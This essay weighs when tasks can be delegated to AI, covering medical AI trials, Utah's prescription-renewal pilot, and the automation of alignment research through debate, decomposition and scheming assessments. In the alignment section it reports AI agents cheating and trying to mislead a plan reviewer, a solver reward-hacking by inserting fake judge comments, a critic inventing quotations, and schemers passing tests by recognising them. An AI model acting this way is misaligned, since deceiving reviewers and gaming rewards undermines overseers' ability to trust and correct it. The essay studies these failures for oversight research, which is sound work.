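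The Swedish trial is good evidence against reserving the whole task of reading scans for humans. Two people reading without AI appear to have missed at least as many cancers as readers using it, and interim results showed that AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. But the AI did only part of the task, including deciding which scans needed a second reader. A radiologist still read every scan in both groups, so the trial didn't test letting the AI mark a scan as normal by itself.

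### Microsoft's diagnostic study

The strongest evidence against reserving diagnosis for doctors comes from a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, has a language model act as a panel of clinicians. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes an earlier version, in which the panel can ask the patient questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, and considers the cost and checks its own reasoning before going on. This is closer to a doctor's work than answering a multiple-choice question, because the system has to decide what to find out.

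Both the AI and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced these results:

| | AI | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row matters more for ordinary medicine because it covers problems that emergency departments see more often. The AI was far ahead on these too, which suggests that its lead on very hard cases doesn't just reflect skill with rare diseases.

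On these figures, keeping the hard cases for a generalist would mean 64 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, compared with 17 for the AI. The AI's average error would have to be almost four times as harmful as a physician's for the two to do equal harm, or about 2.7 times as harmful on the more typical cases. That is possible, but anyone who wants to reserve diagnosis for physicians because the AI's errors are more harmful would need evidence that they are.

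The comparison is less favourable to AI than it looks if the realistic alternative is a specialist. Park (2026), a Korean news report on the study, relays TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle such difficult cases. It also reports that the physicians got only 22% of the 304 hard cases right without reference materials, so their score depended heavily on what help they had. A hospital with the right specialists should compare the AI with them, while a small clinic with one generalist and no specialist within a few hours' travel should probably give more weight to the study as it stands.

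Simulated cases have known answers, so everyone could be scored, but this also limits what the scores can measure. A case gets into a medical journal because somebody eventually worked out what was wrong. Many patients in an ordinary clinic have symptoms that go away without a diagnosis, and the right decision may be to wait. Scores on solved cases therefore can't measure how often an AI would look for a serious disease in someone who is basically well.

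Real patients also forget things, leave things out and describe the same pain in different ways. A simulation can imitate some of this, but its designers decide how. The right diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide better evidence on these points.

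Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study, published in *Science* in April, in which researchers at Beth Israel and Harvard Medical School tested another AI model, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. It matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, some of which used records of emergency patients the hospital had already treated. For one patient with heart inflammation, the model correctly suspected lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The results on real cases weaken the objection that AI does well only on tidy, artificial ones, although these patients' doctors had already asked the questions and recorded the answers.

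Neither study shows who would notice the AI's remaining errors. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO is right more than twice as often as a generalist, so a generalist reviewing its answers might overrule more correct diagnoses than wrong ones. Laboratory tests and the patient's response to treatment are probably better checks than a generalist's approval, because they don't depend on the generalist being a better diagnostician than the AI.

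### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began testing AI on a simpler decision with real patients. In the pilot, a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for such experiments. The chatbot checks for side effects, allergies and drug interactions, asks whether the medicine still works, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers 191 common drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It can't start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

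Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes how the pilot removes human checks in stages. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review renewals soon after the AI issues them. In phase three, they review only a random sample. The pilot moves to the next phase only if the AI has proved consistently safe. According to Healthesystems, phase one covers 250 patients and phase two covers the next 1,000, and every renewal is reviewed in both. But Fierce Healthcare reports that only 10% of cases are checked in phase two, which would be a much weaker safeguard.

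Results from the first five months come from phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | Renewal appropriate | 655 |
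| | Wanted more information, such as laboratory results | 65 |
| Send to a physician (280) | Right to send it | 193 |
| | Too cautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. In 97% of the AI's renewals, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither found appropriate.

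The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician saw only the cases the first had not approved, so a second opinion could raise the AI's score but never lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 655 approvals. According to Utah's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a better comparison, but it shows only that the AI is about as predictable as another reviewer, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong.

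The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal by the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the AI and the physician would both have missed it. The pilot's first phase therefore tests the AI's judgement better than the information it gathers. The state seems to have recognised both problems. A May memorandum discusses whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and the later slides list stronger requirements on records and an outside evaluation of the reported data.

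The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its AI and the supervising physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is mildly reassuring, but people can report an incident only if they notice it and connect it with the renewal. Even if someone had reliably checked 250 patients and found no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, which would be far too high for routine renewals across a whole state.

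Physicians have objected from the start. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition has worsened or that a drug is causing problems. A renewal can be correct on the available information and still miss that chance. But physicians also renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, so the pilot should be compared with what they notice in practice, which it hasn't measured. Keeping the current process also has a drawback, since some patients go without their medicine while they wait for a renewal.

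The feedback in phase one could push the AI towards approving too many renewals. Physicians told Doctronic that 31% of the cases sent to them didn't need their attention, and the company's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said it could "tune the system" to approve more. During phase one, physicians' objections to the AI's renewals counter that pressure. Once the AI issues renewals by itself, physicians will still see unnecessary referrals, but an unsafe renewal may not be seen by anyone who would recognise the danger. The state has said it isn't rushing to reduce overcaution, which seems sensible.

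The random sample in phase three could partly make up for this. Suppose physicians review a tenth of all renewals and 3% of renewals are inappropriate. In every 1,000 renewals, they would see about three of the 30 inappropriate ones, and the other 27 would go through. That protects few patients directly, but it would let the state estimate the error rate and stop the pilot if it rose. The estimate would be more useful if reviewers also looked at the patient's full medical record and at what happened afterwards, such as new laboratory results or a hospital admission.

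*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Phase one was still under way in August. By October, Utah's experiments also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). So the state is expanding its use of AI in medicine before anyone has published evidence on whether Doctronic's renewals lead to better or worse health than a physician's.

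## AI safety research: judgements with no known right answer

A health service can eventually count many of the cancers its readers missed, but researchers who judge whether a new AI model is safe may learn of a mistake only once the model is in use and has perhaps done serious harm. A leading proposal is nevertheless to have agents do more and more of this research, with each generation studying the safety of the next. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

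### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Their argument starts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks such criteria, and competent experts may disagree about it. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two.

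Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but anyone can tell whether it does. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Reviewers tend to make the same mistakes on these tasks, so adding more reviewers doesn't help much. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

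Physicists could recover from that mistake because they could keep experimenting until they found it. Safety researchers can't safely test whether a model would do something harmful by giving it the chance. They rely instead on stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how well these predict the model's behaviour in real use. If that judgement is too optimistic, the developer releases a dangerous model, and the first evidence of the error may be the harm the model causes. If researchers then use the model in the next round of safety research, the error also affects the assessment of its successor.

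This argument applies more to future models than to present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that present models often give themselves away by writing down their intentions or doing something obviously deceptive. Methods that work on these models may not work on more capable ones.

### Ten studies with one shared assumption

The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Even if every study behind it is sound, the assessment can combine them wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. They give no numbers, but a calculation with invented ones shows how much a shared assumption can distort the assessment.

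Suppose 200 of 1,000 possible models are schemers, and each model is tested in ten studies. A model that isn't scheming passes every study, and a schemer has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a schemer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. An average of about 0.2 schemers would get through, alongside the 800 models that aren't scheming.

Now suppose all ten studies rely on models being unable to tell a test from real use, but one schemer in ten can tell. Those 20 schemers behave well in every study and pass all ten.

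| | Schemers that pass all ten | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a passing model is scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent studies | 0.2 | 800 | 0.02% |
| Shared assumption, false for 10% of schemers | 20.2 | 800 | 2.5% |
| Shared assumption, false for 1% of schemers | 2.2 | 800 | 0.3% |

Someone who treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100. Each study's report would still be accurate, since the model did pass each test. Another 90 studies of the same kind would lower the true risk only from 2.46% to 2.44%, because the 20 schemers would pass those too. Testing the assumption itself would be far more useful. If researchers could improve the tests until only 1% of schemers recognised them, the original ten studies would leave a risk of 0.3%.

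In this example, the assumption is known and quantified, but in practice researchers may not know it exists. The links between studies can also change suddenly, for instance if a new model gains an ability that many earlier studies had ruled out. An assessment based on a few key papers would have fewer links to work out, but choosing those papers is another fuzzy judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think engineers' methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other may help, though a map can include only the links somebody has thought of.

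Studies by people share assumptions too, but agents may produce so many studies that the links become harder to see.

### What agents can already do

The best evidence for delegating some of this research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception, complying with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

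For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. It then had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a small model, which a separate program scored on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on each other's methods.

On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would have an ordinary average of 45% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on just one benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

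For each fault, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke the faults.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

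Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't an equal contest. The agents could test and revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it somewhat too high. But a second comparison avoids most of these problems. In 30 runs, agents started from a researcher's idea and could change it, and in another 30 they chose their own starting point. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so a human idea gave the agents no noticeable advantage.

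Reviews of 1,601 attempts found that the agents had cheated in 39, or 2.4%. Usually an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% may leave out cheating that the model fails to recognize.

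In a further test, an agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a behavioural audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some safety training, but the test is still closer to the real job than correcting faults in a very small model.

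All of this depended on good measures. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say it may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to judge. They also point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new or rare, so an agent has no score to improve. They did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks.

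### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

This result fits a prediction by Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), that some parts of alignment research will be much easier to automate than others. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- In *number-go-up* research, they check whether a score has improved. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are of this kind.
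- In *normal science*, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. This takes judgement, but new experiments or mathematical proof can correct it.
- In *conceptual research*, they can only think and argue. Much of philosophy is like this, as is forecasting the distant future.

How hard work is to produce doesn't affect whether Carlsmith would count it as conceptual research. Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it would not qualify, because physicists could test its predictions.

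Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. Safety researchers can run experiments on AI models at computer speed and look inside the models, which biologists can rarely do with their subjects. Agents could do a huge amount of this empirical work, including testing better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in other sciences, though they may not solve them in time.

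Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that the kinds can be kept apart. Even in a seemingly crisp task, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour, an agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret a strange response. Those small decisions affect whether the experiment is valid and which mistakes it shares with other experiments. Carlsmith accepts a version of this point for the final assessment, where someone must combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. But he thinks people could do most of the conceptual work needed to build agents as good as top human researchers. The main disagreement seems to be over whether they could, and nobody has measured how much of the work is conceptual.

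### Training on easier tasks

If human approval is a misleading guide to fuzzy research, agents need another way to learn it. One proposal is to train them on related tasks that people can check and hope the skill transfers. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. To predict them well, the agent may have to learn what drives a model's behaviour.

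An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests learns only about behaviour on those tests. If the tests don't measure honesty very well, the agent could predict the results perfectly and still design a bad experiment, and developers who can't evaluate the experiment wouldn't notice.

Carlsmith suggests studying transfer on problems that people can still mark. Developers could train an agent on physics problems of difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, they would have some reason to trust it at difficulty 3, which they can't mark. This is useful evidence, as long as the agent isn't deliberately behaving differently when people can check its answers. But moving from predicting test results to judging what the tests mean may be a different kind of step from moving to harder physics problems, and several experiments that all miss this difference would be another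 case of linked errors.

### Splitting a question into parts

The other proposal is *scalable oversight*, a set of methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. One such method is *decomposition*, in which people or AI systems split a difficult question into easier ones, answer those, and combine the answers.

Splitting a question into parts and sharing them between an AI and people improves accuracy on some kinds of question but not others. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, GPT-5-mini split questions into parts and answered them. People then answered the parts on which it was less than 80% confident, and the model combined everything into a final answer. Compared with people working without help, this raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on factual search questions and 25 on questions about long texts. It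 made no difference on three sets of questions about whether someone was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suggest this was because the parts were about the subject of the conversation, not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The evidence is weak because there were only about 30 deception questions, but a safety assessment could easily leave out its main question in the same way.

Splitting a task into parts can also make people's errors more like the AI's. In Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, 416 people judged safety-related material such as plans for unsafe actions. Committees of three were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with a version of task-splitting that used Google's Gemini. But on questions Gemini had answered wrongly, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled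 in answers to 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its work. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

The same data suggest that people are worth including if they judge independently. The errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between the errors of a model and those of people working without help. Claude Sonnet alone was right 65.3% of the time, while someone who always knew whether to trust Claude or the unaided people would have been right 78.0%. But nobody had a good way of knowing which to trust. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, and on average even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse than using the better source.

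A more basic objection from Bowkis and colleagues is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy. For example, an assessment might depend on how relevant an experiment on one model is to another, and experts may disagree about that however finely they split the question. Splitting a question can still help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in safety research.

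Second, correct answers to the parts don't guarantee a correct overall conclusion. In the example of the ten studies, a person could check each one, correctly conclude that the model had passed, and still multiply the probabilities as if the studies were independent. That person would have failed to ask what the studies have in common, and no existing method reliably identifies that question.

### Debate

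In *debate*, two AI systems argue in front of a judge who may know less than either of them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. The judge would then only have to recognise a flaw in an argument after the other side pointed it out, rather than find it unaided.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems:

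1. The model writes a solution.
2. In the role of critic, the same model reads the solution and argues that it is wrong.
3. In some versions, the solver replies.
4. A weaker model judges whether the final answer is right. It votes eight times, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. The critic gets the rest, so six votes for the solver give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards to train the model in both roles.

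The mathematics problems had known answers, but Kenton and colleagues used these only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or critic, and late in training it did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

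The critic could fool the judge too. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its word count. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Instructions to be honest and confirm correct solutions lost their effect, because the reward for winning taught the critic to attack solutions whether or not they were correct. Debate still improved training, but it didn't produce the honest argument its inventors had hoped for.

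A critic also has to know more than the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on code and logic puzzles. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7–16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, the judge mostly accepted its claims without checking them, and debate didn't help. One critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

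When people are the judges, debate seems to help more than a single AI adviser, but their accuracy still isn't very good. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while it went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with an adviser arguing for one answer. With two possible answers, 57.6% isn't far above guessing. Combining people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% with a single adviser.

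Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance. Using panels of judges didn't reliably solve the problem. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, a copy that alone was right switched to the majority's verdict 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone was wrong switched only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges switched more often when they were wrong than when they were right. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

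Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who had committed a crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. Pooled together, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side naming the true culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so this gap may have arisen because two of the stories were harder.

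Researchers can score judges on detective stories and mathematics problems because these have known solutions. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both say it is still an open question whether debate works when there is no known solution. In a debate about the ten studies, a critic might point out the shared assumption. That would be very valuable, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely the assumption was to be false, with nothing to check the estimate against. If one model plays both sides, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, both sides may fail to question an assumption they share.

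### What people would keep

Bowkis and colleagues expect the division of work to change as automation advances:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models | Set targets and directions, judge what results show and write the safety assessment |
| **Later** | Propose new methods, measures and directions, and increasingly write the assessment | Evaluate the results, steer the research broadly and allocate resources |

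In the later stage, people would be much like a funding body reading reports on its grants. Bowkis and colleagues describe this as a possibility, and they mainly warn about the move from the first row to the second. If an agent invents a flawed measure of safety, every agent that later optimises for that measure inherits the flaw.

Chen and colleagues propose something close to the early arrangement. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for methods that improve the scores, and people would refine the best methods. Their results give less support to having people choose the agents' starting ideas, at least for faults that someone can already measure. Choosing which faults to measure is a separate task, which the experiment left to people.

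People are not necessarily good at the tasks they would keep. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to make undetected errors in safety assessments too, because flaws in human judgement are what make these tasks hard to supervise. Reviewers share biases, and a whole field can share a false assumption, as physicists did with the aether. Carlsmith adds that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Choosing and training reviewers carefully, or having them debate each other in a structured way, should help, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it would be enough.

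People may therefore be worth keeping involved less because they are accurate than because they make somewhat different mistakes from AI, as they did in Shi and colleagues' data. This advantage shrinks if they see the AI's answer first. The data also come from questions with known answers, so the advantage may not extend to safety assessments.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents and people on finished research projects that are too recent to be in the agents' training data. Researchers could give each group the notes and code up to some point in the middle of a project, then compare how well they carry on from there, using the known results as ground truth. Such a test could cover many fuzzy decisions that researchers make, though only in projects where someone eventually found an answer.

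## Criteria for reserving a task, applied to examples

The lack of a check is only one reason to keep a task from an agent, and it isn't always a good one. A person deciding whether to delegate a task can ask six questions in order:

1. Would an external check catch an error before it does irreversible harm?
2. If not, can someone build such a check at an acceptable cost?
3. If not, who makes fewer or less harmful errors, the agent or the person who would otherwise do the task?
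4. Would one error by the agent repeat across many cases?
5. Is there a limit to the harm?
6. Does a person have to answer for the decision, however accurate the agent is?

If a check would catch enough errors, the delegator can usually skip to the question about accountability. How many errors the check must catch depends on the break-even point in Huang and colleagues' model.

The comparison of errors requires cases with known answers, either because the answers came in later or because the tester withheld them. Without such cases, the delegator doesn't know who is more accurate, and it makes sense to consider how much harm an error could do.

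The limit on the harm a task can do depends partly on how often the task is repeated. Suppose an agent pays 200 customer refunds a day, each up to £50, and a fault makes it pay people who aren't owed anything. If every refund is wrong and nobody checks the accounts until the end of the month, the company loses at most £50 × 200 × 30 = £300,000. Checking the accounts weekly lowers the limit to £70,000. Capping refunds at £1,000 a day lowers it to £30,000, even if the accounts are still checked monthly. A company that can afford the worst case may reasonably delegate the task before it knows the agent's error rate.

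Existing guides ask some of the same questions. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* asks how repeatable a task is, what happens if the output is wrong, how easy mistakes are to spot and how much speed matters. *Delegation*, a lesson for biologists, sorts tasks mainly by how hard the output is to check and what a wrong answer would lead to. Neither asks how often the person gets the task wrong, so following either could mean reserving a task that AI does better than people. For instance, Microsoft suggests that a task too urgent for any review might stay with a person, but nobody would have time to review the person's work either.

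### Four ways to create a check

A task may lack a check only because nobody has set one up. The methods below can all measure how often errors occur, but most protect few individual cases from them.

**Auditing a random sample.** An expert examines randomly chosen cases closely enough to find out whether the answers were right. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of 299 cases would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, because 0.99<sup>299</sup> ≈ 0.05. So an audit that finds no errors in 299 cases gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. If the auditor finds some errors, the same conclusion needs a larger sample:

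| Errors found | Cases needed to put the rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The auditor has to choose the sample size beforehand. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the results look good will eventually pass some agents that should have failed.

The 299 cases are enough whether the agent has handled 10,000 cases or ten million. Checking them takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. But a good agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through all 299 without an error only 22% of the time, so a larger sample that allows a few errors is fairer. An auditor who notices only 80% of errors would have to find none in 373 cases instead of 299.

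**Planting errors.** Planting errors in work before it is reviewed lets someone estimate the reviewer's detection probability and roughly how many real errors remain. Suppose someone plants 50 errors in a batch of reports, and a reviewer finds 30 of them along with 12 real ones. The reviewer seems to catch 60% of errors, so the batch probably contained about 12 / 0.6 = 20 real errors, of which about eight remain. This count is too low if real errors are harder to spot than planted ones, which seems likely.

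It helps to plant at least one error for every rule the check should enforce. In a small test in *The Third Restructuring of Software Form* (2026), each planted fault broke a different rule. A checker without the capacity rule caught every fault except the one that broke that rule.

Cases with known answers work in a similar way. The biologist in *Delegation* has 847 protein sequences and asks an AI for a script to search a database for similar ones. She first tries the script on ten sequences. She already knows the matches for five, expects none for three, and includes two very short ones that might cause trouble. Ten sequences are too few to reveal a rare, random fault. But faults in scripts usually affect a whole kind of input, so the three without matches and the two short ones may be more useful than another hundred ordinary sequences.

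**Tracking outcomes.** Outcomes learned too late to help with one case can still help with the next. *HAIF* (2026) is a framework in which teams that use agents keep a register of what they delegate, set aside time for checking, and record error rates and how often reviewers accept bad work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an error should lower an agent's reputation even if the error is found after the task has closed and the dispute period has ended.

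The main danger is comparing the agent and humans on cases of unequal difficulty. Suppose a hospital tracks medication mistakes caused by discharge summaries, and an agent and the doctors write the summaries equally well. Each causes a mistake in 1% of simple cases and 5% of complicated ones. If the agent gets 900 simple and 100 complicated cases, it causes 9 + 5 = 14 mistakes. If the doctors get 500 of each, they cause 5 + 25 = 30. The agent looks about twice as good only because it got a larger share of simple cases. The hospital could avoid this by choosing at random who drafts each summary.

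**Following up some cases that people normally leave alone** repairs one-sided feedback. US health insurers, for example, often require *prior authorisation*, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Patients can appeal if their insurer refuses. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health-policy research organisation KFF, covers private plans that replace the public insurance for older people. These plans fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Only 11.5% of the denials led to an appeal, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

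About 9% of all denials are known to have changed on appeal. If every patient had appealed, the share could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%, because nothing is known about the 3.6 million denials that nobody challenged. People with the strongest cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 80.7% of appealed denials that changed far too high as a guide to the rest. If independent clinicians re-examined a random 1,000 of the unchallenged denials and found that 200 should have been approvals, the estimated error rate for that group would be about 20%, give or take 2.5 points, or roughly 730,000 requests. KFF notes that some denials change on appeal only because the first request lacked a document, so the clinicians would have to record whether each decision was wrong on the information available at the time.

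### Splitting a task until someone can check each part

Sometimes a task has no check as a whole but some of its parts do. This is the idea behind the contract-first decomposition that Tomašev and colleagues propose. In practice it goes roughly like this:

1. Write down what would show that the result is right.
2. If an available test, proof or inspector can establish that at a reasonable cost, delegate the task.
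3. If not, split the task and repeat the procedure for each part.
4. Agree in advance on the specification, the limits on what the worker may use, and how often it must report.

A discharge summary is the letter that tells a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. Software can compare its list of medicines with the pharmacy's record, its test results with the laboratory's, and its follow-up appointments with the booking system. But no database contains the information needed to check its account of what went wrong, what the doctors were unsure about and what the next doctor should watch for.

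Splitting a task also creates more places for it to go wrong. If an agent gets each of five parts right 95% of the time, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. If a check on each part catches 80% of the errors and the agent then corrects them, all five are right 95% of the time. *Maestro Order* (2026) describes software that coordinates AI models. For this reason, the software splits a task only when it can check each part. Otherwise, it has a model solve the whole task and checks the final result.

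Even if every part of a task passes its check, the whole can be wrong. *Forethought* (2026) acknowledges that a part can meet its contract and still have the wrong meaning. For example, a medicine can match the pharmacy's record exactly even though the doctor meant to stop it. The way the task is split can also be wrong. For AI debate, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formally requires that a checker accept a way of splitting the task only if correct answers to the parts guarantee a correct answer to the whole. The checker may reject a valid split that is too hard to verify.

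Splitting a task might also go on forever. *Eureka* (2026) proves that it must end if each task has a whole-number complexity rank and every part ranks lower than the task it came from. A task of rank 5 can have at most five levels below it. The parts get simpler, but the proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can check them. Deciding whether a frail patient can cope at home, for example, may require a few small judgements that nobody can split further or check before the patient leaves.

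Sometimes people know that part of an answer is wrong but can't find which part. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. A quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose an AI claims that such a number is prime and splits this into thousands of smaller claims, each that the number has no factors in a certain range. The test shows that at least one of these claims is false, but identifying it means finding a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers.

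Researchers disagree about what to do with part of a task that stays uncheckable. Tomašev and colleagues let a delegator mark it for a person or give it to a highly trusted worker. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite, leaving it to the AI model after ordinary software has done everything that has a definite right answer and some other check has covered as much of the rest as possible.

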